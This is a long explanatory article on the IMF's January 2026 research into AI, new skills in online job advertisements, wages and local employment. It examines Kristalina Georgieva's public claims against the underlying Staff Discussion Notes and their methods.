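# The IMF's January 2026 warning on AI, wages and jobs, and its case for supporting workers

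## What the IMF published and what Georgieva said

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), based in Washington, has 191 member countries. It lends to governments in financial trouble, monitors the world economy and advises its members on policy. On artificial intelligence (AI), its economists mainly ask how much the technology will add to growth, whose work it will replace and who will get the money.

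*Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which the IMF published on 14 January 2026, uses millions of online job advertisements to track which new skills employers asked for and how pay and employment changed in the places where they asked for them. The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, presented the results the same day in a blog post, *New Skills and AI Are Reshaping the Future of Work* (2026). She reported that one in ten job advertisements in advanced economies asks for at least one new skill, and that employment in the occupations most vulnerable to AI was 3.6 percent lower after five years in US regions with high demand for AI skills than in regions with less. She argued from this that governments should help workers through the change, and made the case again the following week at the World Economic Forum in Davos.

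The study is a Staff Discussion Note, a type of paper that IMF staff write to draw comments and encourage debate. Each note carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the IMF, its management or its Executive Board, the directors who run the Fund's daily business on behalf of the member countries. The IMF's Research Department did prepare this note, the Fund's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, authorised its release, and Georgieva based her public advice on it. But "the IMF says" is a loose way to describe what eight economists found, and their recommendations don't amount to positions that the Board has taken.

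### Which document is which

Reports about the January 2026 research often mention two older Staff Discussion Notes, so readers can easily lose track of which document a claim came from.

*Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024), which the IMF published on 14 January 2024, estimates how many of the world's jobs are exposed to AI. Georgieva quoted its figures that week in an interview with the news agency Agence France-Presse that the Taipei Times (2024) carried on 16 January. She gave the interview in Washington shortly before leaving for Davos, so a reader could easily mistake it for a comment on the 2026 research, which came two years later.

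The second note, *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI* (Brollo, Dabla-Norris and colleagues, 2024), discusses how governments could use taxes and public spending to cushion workers and spread the benefits of the technology. It dates from 17 June 2024, nearly nineteen months before the January 2026 news that journalists often combine it with. Brollo and colleagues stressed how uncertain the effects of generative AI were, and wanted governments to prepare both for business as usual and for severe disruption. Their proposals could not have been a response to the job losses that Jaumotte and colleagues measured a year and a half later.

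### Exposure and complementarity

All three notes lean on the idea that an occupation is a bundle of tasks, some of which AI can do or help with. *Exposure* is the degree of overlap between what AI can do and what the occupation requires. Cazzaniga and colleagues took their measure of it from an index that the economists Felten, Raj and Seamans published in 2021. The index matches 10 applications of AI against 52 human abilities, then weights each ability by how important it is in a given job and how complex a form of it the job calls for. (The index therefore predates ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022.)

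A job can score high on this index whether AI is likely to help or harm the worker. Judges and office clerks both score high because they spend much of their time on text, which AI has become good at analysing, but hardly anyone expects the two jobs to have the same future.

To separate them, Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, added a measure of *complementarity*, or how likely AI is to assist the people in an exposed occupation rather than replace them. They used O*NET, a US database of the skills and working conditions of each occupation, and judged case by case which features would make a society reluctant to leave the work to an unsupervised machine, such as how critical the decisions are and how grave the consequences of a mistake would be. Both features strongly protect the judge, since few people today would accept a court ruling from an AI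 system with no human behind it. They protect the clerk much less. The risk can differ even within a single courthouse. LSE (2024) published a comparison of judges with paralegals, who face a higher risk of displacement because they research and draft legal texts all day and carry less responsibility for the outcome.

Cazzaniga and colleagues combined the two measures to sort occupations into three groups:

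- High exposure, high complementarity: judges, surgeons, lawyers. AI will probably make these workers more productive, which may raise demand for them and their pay, provided they learn to use it.
- High exposure, low complementarity: clerical workers, telemarketers. AI may carry out key tasks on its own, so employers may need fewer people and pay may grow more slowly. "Automatable occupations" is a convenient short name for this group.
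- Low exposure: dishwashers, performers. AI has little to do here, so it hardly matters whether it would help or replace.

They also described a way to fold both measures into a single score. Write *E* for an occupation's exposure, θ for its complementarity and θ_min for the lowest complementarity of any occupation. The adjusted exposure is then

E × (1 − (θ − θ_min)).

An occupation with the lowest complementarity keeps its full exposure score. In a hypothetical example, an occupation with exposure of 0.8 and complementarity 0.3 above the minimum drops to 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. After this adjustment, professionals and managers score much lower, and clerical workers are the most vulnerable group.

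The complementarity measure is the weak point because it rests on the researchers' judgement of what societies will tolerate, which can change, perhaps faster than occupational databases are updated. Cazzaniga and colleagues noted, for example, that people in low-income countries where trained doctors are scarce may welcome AI medical consultations that patients elsewhere would refuse. High complementarity also does not protect every individual. A lawyer who cannot use the tools may lose work to one who can, and if AI makes each lawyer productive enough, clients may need fewer lawyers.

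### Where 40 and 60 percent come from

The most quoted numbers in this whole debate are that AI exposure covers about 40 percent of jobs globally and 60 percent in advanced economies. Cazzaniga and colleagues got them by ranking occupations by exposure, drawing a line at the median, and counting how many people work in the occupations above it. For the international comparison they used employment data from the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, covering 142 countries. The average country in each income group came out like this:

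| Percent of employment | High exposure, high complementarity | High exposure, low complementarity | Low exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 27 | 33 | 40 |
| Emerging market economies | 16 | 24 | 60 |
| Low-income countries | 8 | 18 | 74 |

Richer countries have higher totals because more of their people work in offices and fewer on farms. Individual countries vary a good deal: the total is close to 70 percent in the United Kingdom and 26 percent in India. (Jaumotte and colleagues repeated the 40 and the 60 in 2026 but gave 28 percent for low-income countries, where the 2024 note has 26. Nothing important turns on the difference.)

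So even under the worst assumptions about every automatable occupation, a third of jobs in advanced economies would be at risk, not 60 percent. But the third isn't a forecast either, because "high exposure" only means more exposed than the median occupation. If every application of AI became twice as capable, the ranking of occupations would stay the same, and so would the 60 percent. The figure shows where in the economy AI is most likely to matter, but not how much it will matter there or when.

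Cazzaniga and colleagues called their measures relative and listed what the calculation leaves out: how fast firms adopt AI, whether the tasks within a job change, whether workers move to other occupations, and whether a more productive economy hires more people overall. They also assumed that an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere. To project incomes, they needed a separate economic model, and its results depended heavily on its inputs, including the size of the productivity gain, which nobody knew. With high complementarity and only a small gain in productivity, the total income of low-paid workers fell by 2 percent while incomes at the top rose by almost 8 percent. With a large gain in productivity, everyone's income rose, by 2 percent for low earners and almost 14 percent for high earners.

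The headlines left out most of this. In the 2024 interview, Georgieva said that 40 percent of jobs globally were "likely to be impacted", which is stronger than "exposed". DW's *AI set to impact 60% of jobs in developed economies* (2024) kept her verb in the title, though the article explained that only about half of those jobs would suffer. Two years later, the headline of Arise TV's *Kristalina Georgieva*, a report on one of her Davos panels, described AI as "threatening" 60 percent of jobs. The stronger word was not based on any new measurement. Georgieva returned to "exposed" in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026), a blog post of 15 October, where the figures were still 40 and 60 percent.

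### The "tsunami"

At Davos in January 2026, Georgieva compared AI to a tsunami at least twice. IANS's *A tsunami is hitting labour market with AI*, dated 21 January, quoted her from one session, and on Friday 23 January she told a panel that AI was "like a tsunami hitting the labor market". Fortune reported her explanation that the tasks AI eliminates are usually those that make up entry-level jobs, so young people struggle to find a good first position. She also expected the middle class to be squeezed, as pay rises at the top and workers whose jobs get no boost from AI fall behind. She asked "Where are the guardrails?" and complained that the technology was moving too fast for anyone to have made it safe or inclusive.

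Georgieva's use of the word "tsunami" can't have been entirely a reaction to the new research on job advertisements, because she had used it twenty months earlier. *AI will hit the labor market like a 'tsunami,' IMF chief warns* (Confino, 2024) reported it from an event in Zurich in May 2024, when she said there was "very little time" to get people and businesses ready.

Her other statements that week were much calmer. In a podcast interview with the World Economic Forum, also at Davos, she said the fear of AI shrinking employment "so far is not proven by data". She based this on the finding that employment rose in US regions where employers asked for more new skills. The reassurance is weaker than it sounded, because that finding covers new skills of every kind, most of them unrelated to AI. For AI skills alone, Jaumotte and colleagues found no gain in overall employment.

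Georgieva again combined alarm with caution in October 2026. On 12 October, at the IMF's annual meetings in Bangkok, she called AI "a slow-moving tsunami", according to The Irish Times' *A slow-moving tsunami* (2026), which also reported her worry that the economy would increasingly favour owners of capital over workers. Three days later, she wrote in her blog post that there was "no apparent impact on the job market" so far and that it was too early to predict the toll. These views are compatible, because particular groups can lose ground while the total number of jobs holds steady, and a warning about the future doesn't require damage in the present. Still, someone who heard only the metaphor would badly overestimate how much harm the IMF believed it had seen.

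### What she asked governments to do

Most of Georgieva's requests in the January 2026 blog post concern skills. She wanted governments to fund training, strengthen the teaching of science, technology, engineering and mathematics, give workers at risk of displacement access to retraining, and redesign education around the cognitive, creative and technical abilities that complement AI. (On the podcast, she spoke of teaching people to learn and adapt, since nobody knows what tomorrow's jobs will be.) She asked for affordable housing and flexible working arrangements, so that people can move to where the jobs are or work remotely. For firms, she wanted easier access to finance, and competition policy strong enough to stop large companies from gaining market power by buying smaller ones for their scarce talent. She also called for better social protection, to support people through difficult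 job changes and help them back into work.

### Percent and percentage points

Much of the evidence behind these requests consists of small changes in shares, where confusing percent with percentage points can change a result tenfold. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, while a change in percent is relative to the starting value. Jaumotte and colleagues found that AI skills appeared in fewer than 1 percent of US job advertisements before 2015 and in almost 5 percent by 2025. The share rose by about 4 percentage points, which is an increase of at least about 400 percent because the share grew to about five times its earlier size.

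Georgieva confused percentage points with percent in the podcast, though her blog post has the figure right. Jaumotte and colleagues had estimated that local employment was 1.3 percent higher for each increase of 1 *percentage point* in the share of advertisements that list a new skill. She spoke of a "1% increase in new skills". In a region where 10 percent of advertisements list a new skill, an increase of 1 percentage point brings the share to 11 percent, while an increase of 1 percent brings it only to 10.1 percent. Anyone who took her words literally would expect the same gain in employment from a tenth of the change.

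The 1.3 percent at the other end of the estimate is a percentage of the number of jobs, so there would be 1,013 jobs where there would otherwise have been 1,000. This differs from a rise of 1.3 percentage points in the employment rate, the share of working-age people who have a job. If that rate were 70 percent, a rise to 71.3 percent would mean almost 1.9 percent more jobs.

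## How the IMF counts new skills in job advertisements

Most of the January 2026 findings are based on the share of job advertisements that list a new skill. Jaumotte and colleagues calculated this share from the records of Lightcast, a company that collects online job ads and sells data about them. They used records from six countries. The US records go back to 2010, the British to 2012 and the German to 2018, while the analysis of Denmark, Brazil and South Africa starts only in 2021.

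### From an advertisement to a data point

Lightcast runs programs that regularly visit websites and copy every job they find, and it has drawn on more than 220,000 sites so far. According to Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology*, the company compares job title, employer and location across sites and treats matches within 60 days as a single ad. Up to 80 percent of what it collects is duplicates. If a hospital advertises for a data analyst on its own website and two job boards, for example, Lightcast counts one ad. But if the hospital kept advertising the same job on different sites for a year, Lightcast would count it six times, so a job that is hard to fill can be counted more often than one filled in a week.

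Next, software searches the text for skills on a list that Lightcast maintains, which now has over 34,000 entries. Lightcast defines a skill very broadly, as anything an employer might use to describe what a job requires, so the list includes "lifting ability" and "greeting customers" as well as Python. The software looks for sequences of words that indicate a skill in context, and it also recognises abbreviations and older names for the same skill.

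For the hospital's analyst, it might find communication, SQL, Python, Power BI and Tableau. The last two, programs for exploring and displaying data, are new skills. The headline statistic counts the ad once, whether it lists one new skill or five. It would probably not count an ad for a cashier, because none of the ten skills that US employers list most often for cashiers is new.

Every four weeks, Lightcast retags its whole archive of job ads using its latest list of skills. When it added "Generative AI Agents" in January 2025, for example, it searched all the old ads for that skill too. Without retagging, every skill would seem to begin on the day Lightcast created a label for it. An old skill will still look new, however, if the software misses the name that employers used for it in 2010.

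### What makes a skill new

Jaumotte and colleagues call a skill new if less than 1 percent of the US ads that list it between 2010 and 2024 date from 2010 or 2011. To allow for changes in the total number of ads, they work with the share of each year's ads that list the skill. Write *s* for that share in a given year. The skill is new if

(s₂₀₁₀ + s₂₀₁₁) / (s₂₀₁₀ + s₂₀₁₁ + … + s₂₀₂₄) < 0.01.

Take "drone inspection" as an example, with invented numbers:

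| Year | Ads listing the skill, per 100,000 US ads | Running total | Running total as percent of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2011 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2012 | 2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 2013 | 4 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 2014–24 (eleven yearly figures added up) | 493 | 500 | 100 |

By the end of 2011, the running total has reached only 0.2 percent of its final value, so drone inspection counts as new. The total passes 1 percent in 2013, so that is the skill's "year of emergence". A skill must also appear in at least 100 US ads overall, a very small number in a data set of tens of millions.

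A skill counts as new if 2010 and 2011 contribute less than 1 percent of its total, which is the sum of its yearly shares of ads from 2010 to 2024. Its average share in 2012–24 therefore has to be more than 15 times its average share in 2010–11. Appearing in fewer than 1 percent of ads in 2010–11 is not enough, since that is true of almost every specialised skill. If harp repair appeared in one ad in 100,000 every year, for example, 2010 and 2011 would contribute two fifteenths of its total, or about 13 percent, and it would fail the test.

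One consequence is that a skill never stops being new. Drone inspection would still count in 2025, twelve years after it emerged. Amazon Web Services, which has sold cloud computing since 2006 and is regularly listed in software engineers' ads, also counts as new. The definition also partly explains the rise in new skills since the early 2010s, because demand for skills that hardly anyone asked for in 2010–11 has to start near zero and can only go up. Readers can therefore learn something from the level it has reached, but not from the fact that it rose.

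The rule also doesn't distinguish new abilities from new products. Generative AI had the largest increase of any new skill in US ads in 2024, followed by Microsoft Edge, a web browser. Germany's top ten for the same year includes milling cutters and industrial dishwashers, which existed before the 2010s. US employers may have only started naming such equipment in their ads later, or the tagging software may be at fault. A few odd entries don't discredit the whole list, but anyone who takes "new skill" to mean an ability that nobody needed in 2010 will overestimate how much work has changed.

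Since only the US records go back far enough, Jaumotte and colleagues applied the American list to all six countries. As a check, they also drew up a separate list for each country of skills that were absent from its ads in 2021 and appeared later. These lists had a similar mix of occupations, with many skills in IT and professional work. The skills overlapped with the American list very closely in the United Kingdom, moderately in Germany and less elsewhere. The American list is therefore a reasonable guide to which kinds of work are changing, but a worse guide to the specific skills employers now want in countries such as Brazil.

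### What the count shows

About 1 in 20 job ads in emerging market economies lists a new skill, compared with the 1 in 10 that Georgieva reported for advanced economies. The data here cover only four advanced economies and two emerging ones, Brazil and South Africa. Ads for managers, professionals and technicians list new skills far more often than ads for other workers. More than half of the new skills are in information technology, partly because software changes so quickly, but hospitals increasingly ask for telecare skills and marketing departments for people who can run a TikTok account. Skills for the energy transition are less prominent than one might expect because many were already in ads by 2010–11 and so don't count as new.

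New skills tend to appear in occupations that are growing. The economists called an occupation "increasing" if its share of a country's ads rose by more than 5 percent between 2021 and 2024. An occupation with 1 percent more new skills in its ads was about 0.4 percentage points more likely to be in this group. This is only a correlation, and software developers are an exception. Their ads list many new skills, but their share of all ads has shrunk, which Jaumotte and colleagues connect to AI tools that automate developers' tasks.

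AI skills account for nearly a third of the new IT skills, so perhaps a fifth of all new skills. They appear in a larger share of the ads that list new skills. In the first half of 2025, almost 5 percent of US ads listed an AI skill, which is about half of the 10 percent that list any new skill. The shares differ because an ad that lists one AI skill and four other new skills counts as an AI ad, though AI makes up only a fifth of the new skills in it.

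### How a language model picked out the AI skills

Researchers usually count AI jobs by listing AI skills and counting the ads that mention at least one of them. O'Kane (2024) noted that versions of this method appear in Stanford University's annual AI Index and in joint work by Lightcast and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The method makes it easy to compare countries and industries, and researchers can also track one or two technologies separately.

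Jaumotte and colleagues let a language model do the choosing. They gave ChatGPT 4.1-nano, a small and cheap model from OpenAI, the skills that had already passed the newness test and told it to put each one into one of three categories:

- AI developer: core skills for building AI systems, such as machine learning in Python, or PyTorch, a library for training models. General software development doesn't count.
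- AI user: skills for using AI tools effectively, such as ChatGPT or the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. General software skills with only a weak link to AI don't count.
- Everything else.

In 2024, about half of the US ads with AI skills listed only skills for using AI, a quarter listed only skills for building it, and a quarter listed both. The split was similar in the other countries. Denmark and the United States had the highest shares of ads with AI skills, while the shares in Brazil and South Africa were below 2 percent.

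I would trust the total more than the split.

The model labelled each skill without the ads, so a skill has the same label wherever it appears. "Generative Artificial Intelligence" is one entry on Lightcast's list, so it gets the same label in an ad for a law clerk who can draft letters with it as in an ad for a researcher who can build it. The economists don't report how often people would have agreed with the model's labels. The model sorted only new skills, so the total leaves out any AI skill that was already established in ads by 2010–11.

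### How skills spread between places

Jaumotte and colleagues tracked how new skills spread between countries by recording when each one first appeared in a job ad in each country. Most appeared first in the United States, the United Kingdom or Germany, though a fair number began in Brazil or South Africa and later spread to the richer countries. Denmark and the United Kingdom typically followed the United States within two to four months, Germany's delay varied more, and Brazil and South Africa took eight to nine months on average.

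In the United States, new skills tend to appear first in California, New York and Texas and reach smaller states later. Other states often lagged California by one or two years or longer in 2010–14 and 2015–19, but many lagged by only a few months in 2020–24. If that is right, workers and governments have much less warning than they used to.

The speed-up may be smaller than it looks. A single ad is enough for a first appearance, so skills tend to appear earlier in places with many ads. Suppose employers everywhere mention some skill in 1 of every 100,000 ads. A state with 200,000 ads a month will probably show the skill in the first month, while a state with 5,000 will need 20 months on average. For the same reason, lags would shrink over time if Lightcast simply collected more ads. The international averages also leave out new skills that didn't spread between countries, which were about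 half of the total in 2021–24.

Education seems to matter for how early an area adopts new skills. The economists compared commuting zones, which are groups of US counties where most people both live and work. Employers were more likely to ask for skills that had first appeared in California if their zone had better literacy and numeracy and more college graduates, and less likely if it had more union members. These are also correlations, and the note cites German research that linked worker representation to retraining and better-quality robots.

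### Who is missing from the advertisements

By Lightcast's own count, its US total has averaged 99.1 percent of the openings in the government's survey of employers since 2013. But the mix of jobs could still be wrong, and the company concedes that construction, food preparation and the arts may be under-represented, because employers there often don't advertise online. *How well do online job postings match national sources*, an OECD working paper, compares Lightcast's data with official statistics in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. The match is considerably better across regions than across occupations or industries. This is reassuring for the IMF's employment results, which depend on comparisons between US regions, but less so for the headline share, which depends heavily on the mix of occupations.

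The bias is worse in emerging economies, where many people work informally or on farms, in jobs that never appear online. So Jaumotte and colleagues reweighted the figures for Brazil and South Africa to count each occupation according to how many people work in it. In an invented example, professionals account for 60 percent of a country's online ads but only 20 percent of its workers. Of the ads for professionals, 20 percent list a new skill, compared with 2.5 percent of other ads. The unweighted share of ads listing a new skill is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 2.5, or 13 percent. With employment weights, it is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 2.5, or 6 percent.

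The correction was about 3 percentage points in Brazil and roughly 10 in South Africa. If South Africa's adjusted figure is near 5 percent, its raw figure must be around 15 percent, higher than the average for the advanced economies. The correction is therefore larger than the adjusted figure, which is a good reason to treat that figure with caution.

The economists didn't adjust the figures for the four advanced economies in their main results, although employment weights would have lowered them by about 2 percentage points on average. The comparison of 1 in 10 with 1 in 20 is therefore between raw and adjusted figures. With employment weights throughout, it would be closer to 8 percent against 5. The economists argued that employment weights may understate the demand for new skills, because growing occupations hire more and vacancies need not match employment. This is a fair argument, but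 it also applies to Brazil.

Reweighting also assumes that unadvertised jobs require the same skills as advertised jobs in the same occupation. That assumption may be badly wrong for someone who repairs phones at a market stall.

Job ads can also understate the demand for new skills. Some firms keep their staff for decades and fill most positions by promotion. When such a firm adopts a new technology, it trains its own people instead of placing an ad. In countries where this is common, demand for new skills can look low even though firms use plenty of new technology.

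### Is one in ten jobs already "enhanced"?

Georgieva's summary of the main result changed over the two months after the note appeared. In her blog post of 14 January, she correctly referred to one in ten job postings. In the Davos podcast from the World Economic Forum (2026), she spoke of jobs instead, saying that "one in 10 jobs require at least one new skill". She offered this as evidence that AI's impact is real, though she added that only half of the new skills had to do with IT.

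On 23 January, Georgieva told her Davos panel that in advanced economies "one in 10 jobs is already enhanced", according to the longer transcript printed by Arise TV. She had just been talking about AI, so Bove (2026), in *AI productivity gains are making the rich richer*, understandably added "by AI" in square brackets when he quoted her for Fortune. By March, she was quoted as saying that one in ten US jobs "requires AI-enhanced skills", in Business Today's interview from the AI summit in New Delhi, *Labour Market Faces an AI Tsunami, says IMF Managing Director Kristalina Georgieva* (2026). The IMF's *The Race for AI-Ready Workers* (2026), an article of 17 February based on the same research, still referred to "job postings" and "new skill".

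The later versions differ from the finding in two ways. First, the finding is about job ads, not all jobs. Jobs with high turnover are advertised more often than jobs people keep for years, so the share of all jobs that need a new skill could be higher or lower than one in ten. Jaumotte and colleagues didn't measure it. Second, the finding covers all new skills, and most of them have nothing to do with AI. The hospital's analyst job is counted because of Power BI and Tableau. In the United States, almost 5 percent of ads ask for new AI skills, about half the figure Georgieva gave Business Today. If the 2024 split still held in 2025, under 4 percent ask for skills in using AI, which is probably what most people would understand by an "enhanced" job.

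Job advertisements can't show whether AI enhances fewer than one in ten jobs. Many people use ChatGPT at work although no ad asked them to, and a survey of workers might well find a much higher share. Her next claim, that people in these jobs earn more and that their spending creates work for others, is based on the same mix of new skills as her reassurance about employment.

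## How new skills affect pay and employment in local economies

Georgieva's optimism about jobs depends on higher pay leading to more local spending, and that spending leading to more hiring. Jaumotte and colleagues studied pay in individual job ads, then compared local economies to see where wages and employment grew faster. They didn't observe spending, so its role is an inference.

### What employers offer for a new skill

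The pay analysis covers 54.3 million US and 5.6 million UK job ads from 2020 to 2024 that state a wage. Older ads were less useful because they often omitted pay. The economists converted all pay to an hourly rate and took the midpoint where an ad gave a range.

A simple comparison of ads with and without new skills would show very little, because software engineers' ads list more new skills than cashiers' ads and would pay more anyway. So they estimated

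log(*w*) = β × *New* + *cell* + *period* + *number* + *error*.

Here *w* is the hourly wage in the ad, and *New* is 1 if the ad lists at least one new skill and 0 otherwise. The *cell* term allows a separate pay level for every combination of year, county, detailed occupation and narrow industry, so only ads within the same combination are compared. The *period* term accounts for differences between hourly, monthly and annual pay, and the *number* term for how many skills the ad lists. β is roughly the percentage difference in pay when an ad lists a new skill in place of an old one. One such comparison would be between two hospitals in the same county that each advertise for a data analyst in 2023 and list twelve skills, but only one asks for Power BI.

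Job ads that listed a new skill offered about 3 to 3.4 percent more pay. For ads with four or more new skills, the premium was 8.5 percent in the United States and 15.1 percent in the United Kingdom. The premium was highest for skills in IT, business and data analysis, and engineering. Low-skill occupations in the United Kingdom were the only broad group with no premium.

AI skills had larger pay premiums on the whole, but the premiums differed between the two countries. In the United Kingdom, employers offered about 7.5 to 8 percent more both for skills in building AI and for skills in using it. In the United States, they offered over 8 percent more for building AI but only about 2 percent more for using it, slightly less than the 2.5 percent for new skills unrelated to AI.

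### Why the skill may not be the reason

Georgieva wrote that employers pay more for workers who acquire emerging skills. The 3 percent estimate doesn't show that anyone who takes a course in Power BI can expect a raise of that size.

One problem is that firms that ask for new skills may simply pay everyone well. Three of the IMF economists checked this in a follow-up paper. Koll, Li and Tavares (2026), in *New Skills, Higher Pay?*, compared US ads from the same employer in the same year, in addition to the earlier restrictions. Almost a third of the premium disappeared:

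| Percent more pay in US ads that list… | Same year, county, occupation and industry | Same employer as well |
|---|---|---|
| any new skill | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| four or more new skills | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| a skill in building AI | above 8 | 5.9 |
| a skill in using AI | about 2 | 1.4 |
| a new skill unrelated to AI | about 2.5 | 1.6 |

(The paper's abstract gives about 9 percent for building AI and 4 percent for using it. Those figures also compare ads from the same employer, but the ads don't have to match on county, occupation and industry all at once.)

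Even within one firm, "data analyst" covers both a graduate's first job and a post requiring ten years' experience. These regressions don't hold required experience constant, so if the senior ad mentions more modern tools, some of the premium is for seniority. Pay ranges are another concern, because the midpoint of a wide range is a poor guide to what anyone will earn. When Koll and colleagues kept only ads with a single pay figure, the premium in the strictest comparison fell from 2.4 to about 1.4 percent. They suggest that firms that publish exact figures may have more standardised pay.

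New skills can also come with lower pay. Job ads that listed new skills in media and communications, for example, offered 3 to 4 percent less than otherwise similar ads from the same firm. This may be because some new tools make a job more routine, so employers can fill it at lower pay.

Some of the evidence does suggest that the skills themselves raise pay. A new job title without new skills brought no extra pay, so employers aren't just paying for novelty. The premium was also markedly larger for skills closely linked to breakthrough patents. Employers probably do value some of these skills, but a worker who learns one would probably gain less on average than the 3 percent Georgieva reported.

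The accounting firm PwC has published much larger figures. Bove cited its 2025 finding, from nearly a billion job ads, that workers with AI skills earn 56 percent more than people in similar jobs without them. The 2026 edition raised this to 62 percent, according to AlgeriaTech. PwC's figures are most likely higher because the IMF economists compared much more similar jobs. Their own estimate fell from 6.5 percent, when they allowed for occupation, industry and county separately, to 2.4 percent in the strictest comparison.

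### From job ads to local economies

Higher pay in some ads doesn't mean that a town as a whole is better off. A firm that hires two well-paid analysts may let five clerks go. Jaumotte and colleagues therefore compared US commuting zones between 2013 and 2023, using wages and employment from the American Community Survey, a large official household survey. They followed well-known studies of industrial robots and estimated an equation of this form:

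Δ ln(*Y*₍c,d₎) = β × Δ*N*₍c₎ + γ × *X*₍c₎ + *a*₍d₎ + *b*₍s₎ + *e*₍c,d₎

- *Y* is the average hourly wage, or the number of people employed, in commuting zone *c* and demographic group *d*. An example of a group is women of a certain age range with a college degree.
- Δ means the change from 2013 to 2023. Economists call this a "long difference" because it ignores the years in between. A small change in the logarithm, ln, is about the same as a percentage change.
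- *N* is the percentage of the zone's job ads that list a new skill.
- *X* stands for the zone's earlier characteristics, such as education, unemployment, the share of jobs in manufacturing and the share of residents aged 60 or over. γ measures how much they matter.
- *a* allows each demographic group its own trend, and *b* does the same for each state *s*.
- *e* is everything else that affected wages or employment.
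- β is the number of interest, the percentage change in *Y* for each extra percentage point of ads with a new skill.

Local growth can raise both wages and demand for new skills, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the skills on wages. If a chip factory opened near Boise, for example, wages could rise while local firms expanded and advertised for data analysts and social media managers. New skills and wages would then rise together even if the skills had no effect on wages.

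### Borrowing the answer from California and Britain

To get around this, the economists used a *shift-share* measure. It starts from the fact that a zone's demand for new skills depends partly on which occupations its people work in:

Δ*N*₍c₎ = Σ₍o₎ (*L*₍c,o₎ / *L*₍c₎) × Δ*N*₍c,o₎

*L*₍c,o₎ is the number of people in zone *c* who worked in occupation *o* in 2000, and *L*₍c₎ is the total number who worked there. The "share" is the first number divided by the second. The "shift", Δ*N*₍c,o₎, is the rise in the percentage of that occupation's job ads that list a new skill. The formula multiplies the share by the shift for each occupation, and Σ adds up the results.

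In an invented example, the percentage rises by 10 points for professionals and 1 point for everyone else. A town where professionals hold 30 percent of jobs gets 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1, or 3.7 points. A town where they hold 10 percent gets 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.9 points.

This doesn't yet solve the Boise problem, because the shifts in the formula are still local. (The main text of the note describes them as nationwide and the annex as local.) So the economists built an *instrument*, a stand-in variable that should predict a zone's demand for new skills without being affected by events there:

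*Z*₍c₎ = Σ₍o₎ (*L*₍c,o₎ / *L*₍c₎) × *N*₍California 2013, o₎ + Σ₍o₎ (*L*₍c,o₎ / *L*₍c₎) × *N*₍UK 2013, o₎

The instrument keeps the same shares but replaces the local shift with the percentage of each occupation's ads that listed a new skill in California or the United Kingdom in 2013. New skills tend to spread from these early adopters, so an occupation that already needed them there would probably need them in Idaho later. The economists first used the instrument to predict how much demand for new skills would rise in each zone, then tested whether wages and employment grew more where the predicted rise was larger. This removes the most obvious form of reverse causation, because the Boise factory can't have changed what British employers wrote in their ads years earlier.

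### The American results

For each extra percentage point of ads with a new skill, Jaumotte and colleagues estimated that wages rose by 2.3 percent and employment by 1.3 percent. The share of ads with new skills grew by 3.3 points over the period, so the predicted gains are

2.3 × 3.3 ≈ 7.6 percent for wages and 1.3 × 3.3 ≈ 4.3 percent for employment.

These are differences between a zone with average growth in new skills and an imaginary zone with none, not estimates of what new skills did for the United States. If Denver gains a thousand jobs that would otherwise have been in Omaha, Denver does better in the comparison, but the country has no more jobs than before. Huang (2025) made the same point about local studies of AI, and used a model of the whole economy to estimate national effects from local ones. In that model, when one more firm in every thousand adopts AI, the share of people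 with a job changes by between −0.20 and +0.15 percentage points, depending on how much AI saves. So the direction of the national effect can be unclear even when the local effects are known.

Movement between places matters a lot here. In the same sentence as the employment gain, Jaumotte and colleagues mention that the estimated effect on population is 5.3 percent. They presumably mean this as a counterpart to the 4.3 percent, since 5.3 percent for every single point would imply enormous migration. Consider a zone with 100,000 residents, 60,000 of whom have jobs:

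| | Without the rise in new skills | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 100,000 | 105,300 |
| People with jobs | 60,000 | 62,580 |
| Percent with a job | 60.0 | 59.4 |

Employment grew, but population grew slightly more, so the share of residents with a job didn't rise. The small fall in the example means little because both estimates are uncertain, and some of the additional residents may be children or pensioners. But on these numbers, newcomers could account for the whole job gain, and there's no sign that existing residents became more likely to work.

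People who move for a better job usually benefit, and an area that attracts them is doing something right, but such moves weaken the case for reading the 1.3 percent gain as job creation. At Davos, Georgieva said total employment "seems to slightly increase", as Bove reported. That is a fair description of the regions that adopted more new skills, but not yet of the country as a whole.

Migration could also affect the wage result. The economists compared people of the same sex and similar age and education, so an influx of graduates wouldn't raise the estimate merely because graduates earn more, but an influx of unusually able graduates would. Roncone (2025) gives reason to expect some sorting of this kind, finding in *The Impact of Within-Occupation Technological Change on Spatial Sorting and Wage Inequality* that innovation shifts American work towards cognitive tasks, especially in dense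 areas. Rents also tend to rise where many people arrive, which leaves workers with less of any wage gain.

### Who gains, and where the money comes from

High-skill occupations, such as management and engineering, gained the most, and low-skill occupations also gained. The effects on middle-skill jobs, both white-collar jobs such as clerical work and blue-collar jobs, were smaller and not statistically significant.

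Economists call this pattern *job polarization*, meaning that high-paid and low-paid work grows while middle-paid work shrinks. They first described it in earlier waves of automation, when computers and robots took over routine work such as bookkeeping and assembly, which often paid middling wages, but couldn't manage a department or clean a hotel room. Jaumotte and colleagues think new skills reinforce the pattern and may contribute to the shrinking of the middle class. They found no significant gains for middle-skilled workers in regions with more new skills, but this doesn't mean those workers lost out, and any gains may have been too small to detect.

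Cleaners and waiters can also benefit when employers ask for new skills such as Power BI. The economists' explanation is that better-paid workers buy more local services, which need low-skilled staff. They call this explanation "likely" in the main text but present it as a finding in the abstract.

Workers' spending is a well-known source of other local jobs. Bove mentioned research in San Francisco which found that each new technology job led to 4.4 other local jobs, for people such as cooks, shop assistants, teachers and dentists. But each new technology job came with a whole salary to spend, while Georgieva described the much smaller increase in spending when people's jobs pay better.

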